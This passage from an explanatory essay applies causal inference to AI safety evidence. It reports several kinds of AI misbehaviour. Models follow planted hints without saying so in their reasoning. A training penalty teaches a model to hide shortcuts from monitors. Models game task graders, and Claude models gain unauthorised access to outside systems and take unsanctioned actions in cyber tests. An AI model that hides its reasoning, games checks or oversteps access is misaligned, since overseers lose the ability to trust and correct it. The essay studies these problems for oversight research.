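Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. Disclosure averaged 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the type of hint:

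| What the hint told the model | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8 per cent of the time here, nearly twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The measured rate also depends on the choice of judge. With a method that first searched for keywords, average disclosure was 82.6 per cent, and disclosure of the professor hint was 97.3 per cent. The model apparently names the professor much more often than it openly relies on the professor's opinion.

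By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of responses acknowledged the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6 per cent did so in the final answer. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

### At which level is a hint experiment?

The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls Turpin's method observational rather than interventional. That is true of the reasoning, which Turpin and colleagues read but did not alter. But they did alter the prompt, so they have interventional (level 2) evidence that the hint affects answers. They do not have level 2 evidence that the hint's influence bypasses the reasoning.

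Whether a hint changed the answer in a particular run is a level 3 question, because it depends on what the model would have answered in that run without the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted option in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and 60 per cent with it. In up to a third of the hinted runs where it picked this option, it might have done so anyway. If the model disclosed the hint exactly when it made a difference, its measured disclosure rate could be as low as 67 per cent. A different answer in one earlier run does not prove that the hint made the difference, since the model might have given that answer by chance. Young reduces the problem by always taking the most likely next token and fixing the seed where possible, which brings the comparison close to the exact reruns researchers can do with saved noise.

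### Can a hint work through reasoning that never mentions it?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate, though incomplete. They tested three small models, and the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the responses influenced by the hint as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those responses with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. The reasoning therefore affected some answers even though it did not mention the hint.

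Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to show that a hint can affect a model's answer partly through written reasoning that never mentions it. In a hypothetical example of this method, a model picks the hinted answer 10 per cent of the time without the hint and 70 per cent with it. Researchers take the reasoning the model wrote with the hint, paste it after the prompt without the hint, and let the model answer. The model now picks the hinted answer 50 per cent of the time, so the reasoning alone accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points, perhaps because it dwells on arguments for that answer.

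This indirect effect has the form of a level 3 quantity in Pearl's scheme, because it pairs a prompt that omits the hint with the reasoning that would have followed the hint. But researchers can sample it directly, as the auditors did with the recoloured car.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeatedly and measured how often at least one response mentioned the hint. For Gemma and the professor hint, this figure was close to 90 per cent with 16 attempts. It hardly rose with more attempts when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the answer. The researchers take the rise from repeated sampling as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. This gives limited reassurance for oversight, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of responses would reach about 90 per cent with 16 attempts, and a person reading one response would usually see no mention.

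Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They estimate that 21.7 per cent of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning rely on the chain of thought as an account of how the model works, and that 14 of the 35 medical papers do so.

How much this matters in practice also depends on how often models follow hints. Dhoot's *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separates this from how often they conceal having done so. For example, a model that follows 40 per cent of hints and conceals a quarter of those has a hidden influence on 10 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for a model that follows 5 per cent of hints and conceals four fifths of those, even though the second model's disclosure rate is much worse. Across 11 models, Dhoot found that simple hints were followed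 without acknowledgement at well above the baseline rate, but hints that needed computation were followed at close to that rate. This fits the idea that a model has to write out difficult steps to use them.

### Changing the reasoning and rerunning

Researchers can also intervene on the reasoning itself. Young recounts that in 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasons for leaving a particular item out of a list into models' reasoning, and this reliably changed the lists. When asked why the item was missing, the models generally did not give the inserted reason.

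Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of each sentence in a piece of reasoning. For a sentence S, they:

1. keep the text up to and including S, generate the rest 100 times, and record the final answers;
2. keep only the text before S and let the model continue 100 times, writing its own replacement, T;
3. discard the runs where T means much the same as S, using a measure of similarity;
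4. compare the two distributions of answers.

The importance of S is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions:

Importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced by a different T) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

If the model answers correctly 30 per cent of the time with S replaced and 80 per cent with S kept, and its wrong answer is always the same, the importance of S is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. The importance is 0 if replacing S makes no difference.

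Bogdan and colleagues call this "counterfactual importance", but it is a level 2 quantity because it compares averages over fresh runs. The sampler chooses T at random, which serves the same purpose as the coin flip in a randomised trial. To ask whether this run would have ended differently without S, researchers would also have to specify what happens to the random noise used in sampling every later sentence.

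They applied the method to 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard maths problems. Sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps were more important than sentences that carried out calculations. But when they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations had the largest effects. A calculation can change the answer the model would give at that moment even if an earlier plan made the calculation nearly inevitable.

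In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits to get 20, but the first 6 needs only three (110), so the right answer is 19. Its chance of success fell steadily until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the useful calculations.

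Removing a sentence once may not remove its content. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often write the same idea again later, much as backup heads can take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. It therefore adds a measure of the effect of keeping the content out of the whole trace. An idea that the model would soon have had anyway can score low on the original measure, which tests the effect of removing the sentence, and high on the new one. Both scores are valid because they measure different effects.

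### When training breaks the link between reasoning and behaviour

Like a probe used as a monitor, written reasoning can help overseers catch misconduct if it contains signs that correlate with misconduct. This is a level 1 requirement. The evaluation group METR took this view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), and its experiments suggested that written reasoning may contain enough information for monitoring in practice. The weakness of relying on this correlation is that training can change it.

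Google published an example in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was a small one and not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

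- terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An overseer who flagged every mention of a shortcut would have caught 88.8 per cent of shortcuts before the training and 63.6 per cent afterwards. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 before the training there were 126 afterwards, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

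When a model's plan to take a shortcut leads it both to take the shortcut and to mention it in its reasoning, the mention is good evidence of the shortcut. But reducing such mentions doesn't necessarily reduce the shortcuts. The penalty rewarded the model for leaving the mentions out, which weakened the correlation that monitoring depends on. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

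The figures before and after training don't by themselves show that the penalty was responsible, because other things change during training. Google also reports a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is level 2 evidence that the penalty was the cause, though from only one pair of runs.

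Removing this pressure does not guarantee openness either. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Would the model have acted differently outside a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Developers can investigate this by changing what the model believes about its situation. *why do models task game* studied why models try to satisfy a task's grader without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In DeepSeek v4 Pro, beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points all causally influenced this behaviour.

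That is level 2 evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour, but believing that someone is watching differs from believing that the situation is a test. Real users' conversations may be monitored, and a model might suppose that nobody will look closely at a test, so an experiment on one belief does not measure the effect of the other.

Researchers also usually change the belief indirectly, by editing the prompt, and an edit can affect more than the belief they mean to change. Suppose a prompt says that the scenario is an exercise and that the people in it are invented. Removing the first statement raises refusals from 60 to 65 per cent, and removing both raises them to 85 per cent. Most of the increase comes from making the possible victims seem real, which could make a model more careful whether or not it suspected a test. Attributing the whole increase to test awareness could therefore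 overstate its effect.

An edit can also fail to change the belief. Suppose a model follows a safety rule 95 per cent of the time when it believes it is being tested and 75 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Removing a cue lowers the share of runs in which it believes this from 90 to 60 per cent, so the model follows the rule in 93 per cent of runs with the cue and 87 per cent without it. That difference is 6 points, while the effect of the belief is 20. Dividing the 6 points by 0.3, the change in the share of runs with the belief, gives the 20-point effect. This method uses the cue as an instrumental variable, and it works only if researchers can measure the belief well and the cue has no other effect on behaviour.

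Steering the model's activations could change the belief without touching the prompt, but it would need the same controls as steering for refusal.

What should stay fixed also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a test about an invented company were real, the company would exist, its files would probably be longer and messier, and the model's actions would have consequences. A researcher should hold all of these constant to find out whether the belief itself affects behaviour, but let them change to predict behaviour in ordinary use, where the model will face all these differences at once.

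The hardest case is a single run in which the model may have suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The investigator doesn't know what the model believed or what it would have done if it had believed something else. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of being tested, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the results. Similar tools failed on Karvonen and colleagues' own cases, which were easier because anyone could check the causes by editing the prompt. They regard this failure as a bad sign for using the tools to detect unspoken awareness.

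## Would AI systems be safer if they reasoned causally or had counterfactual objectives?

The experiments described so far give people evidence about an AI system. Another proposal is to change the system, either by improving its causal reasoning, which is part of the idea behind the Shanghai scheme's Reflectable layer, or by giving it an objective that refers to causes. Better causal reasoning makes a system more capable whatever its aims are. A causal objective can remove some motives for bad behaviour, but it depends on a causal model that data often can't determine, and on someone deciding which effects should count.

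### Are learned models confined to association?

In 2018, Pearl argued that a system stays at level 1 as long as it optimises some property of observed data without reference to the world outside the data. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. In 2026, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* made the same claim about language models.

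As the second section explained, the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't confine a system trained on text to level 1, because text contains causal assumptions and reports of experiments. Many systems also act during training. A coding agent experiments on a program when it edits the code, runs it and sees whether the tests pass. Pearl acknowledged that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by carrying out actions, as children do through play. His claim fits a model trained only on sales records much better than it fits a coding agent. Still, a correct answer about a new intervention requires more than correlations, and a model may have learned a false assumption from its training text.

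CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, tested whether language models could do causal calculations. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across Pearl's three levels, each describing a small causal graph and some probabilities. GPT-4 got about 62 per cent right, or 70 per cent when prompted to identify the graph, question type and formula. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are of historical interest. The questions also supply the causal assumptions, so a high score would show that a model can calculate with them, but not that it can identify causes in the world.

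More recent evidence comes from the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in the previous section, where models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, including in new cases. This is a narrow level 2 skill. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses an older result, in which a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards that could not have come up in training.

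### What an agent must know in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt start from what an agent can do instead of what data it saw. They proved that any agent which adapts well enough to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. "Well enough" refers to regret, which is how far the agent's expected score falls below the best achievable one. The main assumptions are:

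- The agent has low regret after every local intervention on the environment's variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its score. This holds for a diagnosis but not for most control tasks.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment.

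The agent may know which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The result holds for almost all decision tasks, and the exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an AI system sends patients to intensive care or to an ordinary ward. It scores 1 for sending a patient with a complication to intensive care or a patient without one to the ward, and 0 otherwise. An outsider knows these scores and wants to find p, the chance that a patient would have the complication if given a certain drug, written P(complication|do(drug)). The system decides before it knows whether a complication has occurred, and the outsider sees only its decisions, not the patients.

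1. If every patient gets the drug, the ward has an expected score of 1 − p and intensive care has p. The ward is ahead by 1 − 2p.
2. If every patient gets the drug and also, by a second intervention, the complication, intensive care is ahead by exactly 1.
3. Now mix the two, using the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The options are equally good when q(1 − 2p) = 1 − q, which means that p = 1 − 1/(2q).
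4. Vary q and watch for the point where the system switches. If it switches from intensive care to the ward at q = 0.714, then p is 0.3.

Repeating this with the drug withheld gives the other probability, and if the two differ, the drug affects the complication. (If p is above one half, the second intervention has to prevent the complication instead.) Richens and Everitt show that the same approach recovers the causal graph and its probabilities for all the variables that affect the score. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its switching points are slightly off, so the recovered model has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

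This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent's best choices under interventions are already level 2 information. Surprisingly, this small part of level 2 determines the rest. Richens and Everitt also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not make learning possible. If the training data and the system's built-in assumptions don't identify the causal relations, the agent can't adapt as their theorem requires.

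No real agent can cope with every local intervention on its environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle a smaller set of interventions to have learned part of the causal model. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that does this.

### World models in agents with many goals

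*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for agents that face new goals in an environment whose rules don't change. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

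The proof again uses either-or choices. For example, we could offer a robot two goals, to have a sticky door open on at most k of its next 100 attempts or on more than k. If each attempt works 30 per cent of the time, the better goal changes at around k = 30, so a competent robot's choices reveal how sticky the door is. In general, if P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

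√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11, and this bound shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Their average error still fell at about the predicted rate as they learned longer goals.

Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities.

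The world model in this theorem is interventional because it gives the effects of the agent's actions, but it can leave out other causal relations. If two variables always change in the same step, the agent can plan without knowing which affects which. It would need to know this to predict what happens when something else changes one of them. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does, and Richens and colleagues suggest that this hints at a version of Pearl's hierarchy for agents.

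They think it could be useful for safety to extract a capable agent's world model and check the agent's plans against it. But the bound is weak for rare events, which a safety check may depend on. With the same n and δ, the estimate for an outcome with a true probability of 0.1 per cent could be off by 0.7 percentage points, seven times the probability itself.

Neither theorem addresses whether an agent's goals are good. Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any objective defined on the same variables. A recommender with an accurate causal model of what changes its users' tastes could use it to leave those tastes alone or to make them more predictable, depending on its objective.

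### Reading incentives off a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses objectives with causal influence diagrams, which extend causal graphs. These diagrams have decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. From the graph, designers can work out which variables an agent may have an incentive to observe and which it may have an incentive to control. For instance, they may want to check that a system for sorting job applications has no reason to use ethnicity, or that a reinforcement learning agent has no reason to take over the mechanism that calculates its reward.

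In a causal diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. A recommender's diagram has such a path, because the articles it shows affect users' tastes, and their tastes affect how often they click. Whether the recommender actually has this incentive depends on the equations behind the arrows. If the diagram is right and has no such path, the agent has no incentive to control the variable, whatever the equations are.

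### A recommender that gains nothing by changing tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to cut the path inside the objective. They call users' tastes a "delicate" part of the environment, since it is hard to say which tastes would be good and easy to do damage by manipulating them. So they don't try to reward good tastes. The agent is scored as if its actions had no effect on tastes at all:

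Value of a = expected reward if the agent does a, with tastes as they would have been under a default action ā

Suppose a user clicks on 60 per cent of cooking articles and 50 per cent of political ones. Seeing a political article today would raise the political rate to 90 per cent tomorrow, while seeing a cooking article would change neither rate. Tomorrow the recommender will show whatever the user is most likely to click, which by default is cooking.

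| Shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary score | Clicks tomorrow with default tastes | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Politics | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

An ordinary recommender shows politics because doing so makes the user keener on politics. With the path-specific objective, it shows cooking instead, because it is not rewarded for changing the user's interests. It can still respond if an election makes the user keener on politics.

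The score is a level 3 quantity, because it combines what follows from one action with the tastes that would have followed from another. Experiments can't identify it over more than one step without further assumptions. For example, today's article might affect how long the user stays on the site, which affects later clicks and later tastes. The score depends on the actual time on the site for its effect on clicks and the time under the default for its effect on tastes, but no user can supply both. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or freezing tastes at their present values.

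If these estimates are wrong, the recommender will cater to tastes its users don't have, and its recommendations may suffer. It still has no incentive to change users' tastes, provided the estimates don't depend on what it does. An error in the diagram is more serious. If the designers treat a user's viewing history as an ordinary variable, although it partly records the user's tastes, the path through viewing history stays open and the agent can still benefit from shaping it.

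Even with the right diagram, a system with no incentive to influence something can still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But tastes drifted under all three, and some drift occurred even when recommendations were random. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the environment is stable, meaning that it withstands unintended side effects.

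Another of their examples shows the agent's indifference. A robot is hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short route beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, but an agent with the path-specific objective has no motive to do so and takes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route and has no motive to help them.

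### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, go further and put concern for the person into the objective. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. An agent that maximises survival is indifferent between them, because 80 per cent of patients live either way. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it.

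The four types of patient from the first section show the difference. The figures for Treatment 2 are calculated on the assumption that whether the drug kills a patient is independent of whether the disease would have killed that patient without treatment.

| Type of patient | Untreated | Treated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | lives | lives | 50% | 40% |
| Helped | dies | lives | 30% | 40% |
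| Harmed | lives | dies | 0% | 10% |
| Doomed | dies | dies | 20% | 10% |

Harm is the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, here no treatment. If the agent did a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a,x,y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y*|a,x,y) × max(0, U(ā,x,y*) − U(a,x,y))

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that might have followed the default ā, and U is the person's utility. The maximum sets cases where the default would have been worse to zero, so they don't cancel out the harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Benefit, defined in the same way with the signs reversed, is 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the gain in survival.

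A harm-averse agent maximises U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

### What if the model of harm is wrong?

The calculation needs the full structural causal model, which a trial would not supply. A perfect trial of either treatment would find that 50 per cent of patients live without it and 80 per cent with it, which is consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of patients. Richens and colleagues suggest using upper bounds when the model is unknown. Here the trial gives the same bound for both treatments, so the agent can tell the treatments apart only if it knows how the drugs work.

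A wrong model can lead to more deaths. Suppose a better version of Treatment 2 cures 85 per cent of patients and kills 15 per cent. Under the same assumption as before, its expected harm is 0.075, so it scores 0.775, and an agent with λ = 1 chooses Treatment 1. But if the drug kills only patients who would have died anyway, it harms nobody. By choosing Treatment 1, the agent then lets five more patients in every hundred die without preventing any harm.

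Richens and Everitt suggest that capable agents could supply the causal models that definitions of harm require. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because the model recovered from an agent is only enough to answer questions about association and intervention (levels 1 and 2). Harm depends on how two outcomes are related in the same person, which is a counterfactual question (level 3).

The model is easier to defend in some settings. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have got. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100 she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never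 picks the clever trade, however cautious it is, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment. It can't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant never reduces Alice's expected return, and it takes the clever trade if it is averse enough to harm. The counterfactual is credible here because one small investor hardly moves the market.

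Richens and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains. This includes rewards learned from human feedback. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would do at least as well for the person and cause less harm. The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. The harm-averse objective never favours a needlessly harmful action, but this guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true causal model after the change.

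### Harm compared with what?

The definition also needs a default action, and causal knowledge alone does not provide one. If Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had. Few people would say she harmed him, unless she was a shop assistant and he had already paid. Richens and colleagues change the default to fit the situation, so that Alice keeps the clubs by default in the first case and hands them over in the second.

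Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on which causal paths are included. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two stories have the same causal model with different labels, yet many people think that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues get this answer by counting only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot. They acknowledge that their definition leaves such choices to the person using it, as measures of treatment effects do. A scientist can choose case by case, but the designers of an AI agent would have to choose in advance, for situations they haven't thought of, or trust the agent to choose.

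Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition, which roughly counts an action as harmful if it causes an outcome below some acceptable level. Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts too many actions as harmful. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer doesn't swim out to him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer didn't. On the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer had no way to save him.

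### Can avoiding harm lead in a circle?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm* that comparing treatments by harm can produce a circular ranking. In their invented example, doctors can leave latent tuberculosis untreated or use strong or weak antibiotics. The outcomes, from worst to best, are death (1), tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2), tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3), latent tuberculosis (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without them (6).

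| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

Whatever we assume about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong, and at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches when the switch helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

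This is a good reason to consider how much each patient gains or loses instead of only counting patients, but it doesn't refute the harm-averse objective. With a fixed default, that objective gives each treatment a single score, so its preferences can't be circular. Even if the current treatment becomes the new default after every switch, a harm-averse agent switches only when expected utility rises by more than the penalty for harm, so it can never return to a treatment it has left. If we use the numbers from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, and the agent keeps whichever it started with. This bias towards the status quo may be a separate fault.

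Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define harm as a fall in expected utility, a level 2 quantity that trials can identify. By that definition, the two treatments for the deadly disease are equally good, so it loses the distinction that the counterfactual definition was meant to capture.

### Two revolvers

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raise a harder objection in *Russian roulette* (2024). A person must play with one of two revolvers, each with one bullet, and can choose six chambers or seven. Seven is better because it lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. But if the outcomes with the two guns are independent and six chambers is the default, switching to seven has a 14.3 per cent chance (1/6 × 6/7) of saving a player who would have died and an 11.9 per cent chance (5/6 × 1/7) of killing one who would have lived. Anyone who gives harm more than 1.2 times the weight of benefit will therefore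 stay with six chambers, even though the chance of death is higher.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the same preference can be reasonable in other decisions. Suppose that 86 per cent of people under arrest would avoid rearrest if a court demanded cash bail, and 83 per cent if it released them without it. These are the same odds as with the two revolvers, but declining to impose bail for such a small gain doesn't seem absurd. The paper accepts that the preference makes little sense in Russian roulette, and concludes that whether a counterfactual utility is sensible depends on the decision. The bail example is not decisive, though, because bail is itself a burden, and an ordinary utility function could include that burden without any counterfactuals.

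One of Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedies is to treat each potential outcome as a probability instead of a fixed fact about the person. Nothing about a player determines where the cylinder stops, so the seven-chamber gun gives every player a better chance of surviving, and choosing it harms nobody.

The same move also changes whether Treatment 2 counts as harmful. If survival without treatment and the effect of each drug are pure chance, both treatments raise every patient's chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent and neither does harm. If survival without treatment and a fatal reaction to Treatment 2 each depend on some fixed trait of the patient, Treatment 2 kills some people who would certainly have lived without it. A harm-averse agent would have to know which is true, but a trial that gives each patient one treatment or the other produces the same survival rates in both cases.

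## Does a higher level of evidence buy a safety guarantee?

A safety guarantee has to specify which behaviour it covers, on which inputs, and how often the behaviour may occur, if ever. For example, we could test the claim that a model gives out working weapon instructions in response to fewer than one in a million requests like those users sent last month, whereas "This model is safe" is too vague to test.

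A question at any level can be about an average or about every case, so its level doesn't settle any of these points.

| Level | Claim about an average | Claim about every case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model refuses 99 per cent of the harmful requests users send | The model refuses every harmful request users send |
| 2 | Adding a steering vector raises refusals on a set of jailbreaks from 20 to 50 per cent | With the vector added, the model refuses every jailbreak in the set |
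| 3 | Steering would have stopped 60 per cent of last year's successful jailbreaks | Steering would have stopped all of them |

Even if steering would have stopped all of last year's jailbreaks, next year's may work differently.

Averages can also hide new failures. Suppose an update cuts a model's failures on 10,000 test prompts from 100 to 50. It might have fixed 50 failures and caused none, or fixed all 100 and caused 50 new ones, perhaps all in medical questions.

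### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 requests independently and at random from some population, and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is below 5 per cent if p is above about 0.03 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03 per cent. In general, the 95 per cent upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

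A model with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses. Showing that a model fails at most once in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would also have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a model fails in a tenth of conversations longer than 100 turns and never in shorter ones. If only one test in 10,000 is that long, the failure rate in testing is 0.001 per cent, and the developer has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests. If one real conversation in 100 is that long, the failure rate in use is 0.1 per cent, more than three times the bound.

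The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 requests, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would give a bound of about 3 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to level 2 experiments, such as runs with a steering vector added.

Real failures can be concentrated in unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity, a rate of less than one per 100 million. But all four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The average over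 all the transcripts is therefore very weak evidence about the risk under those conditions.

The count also depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the incidents because it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a rate of about 11 to 35 per cent in that setting. This range doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

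### Carrying a result to a new setting

Transportability is the theory of when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another. Elias Bareinboim and Pearl developed it using diagrams like this one:

```
S → Z → Y ← X
```

Here X is whether researchers add a steering vector, Y is whether the model refuses, and Z is the form of a harmful request, which is either plain or disguised as fiction. S marks where the laboratory and deployment differ. Its only arrow goes to Z, so the mix of requests may differ between the two settings, but steering has the same effect on requests of a given form. We can then calculate the refusal rate in deployment, P*, from laboratory results and the deployment mix:

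P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

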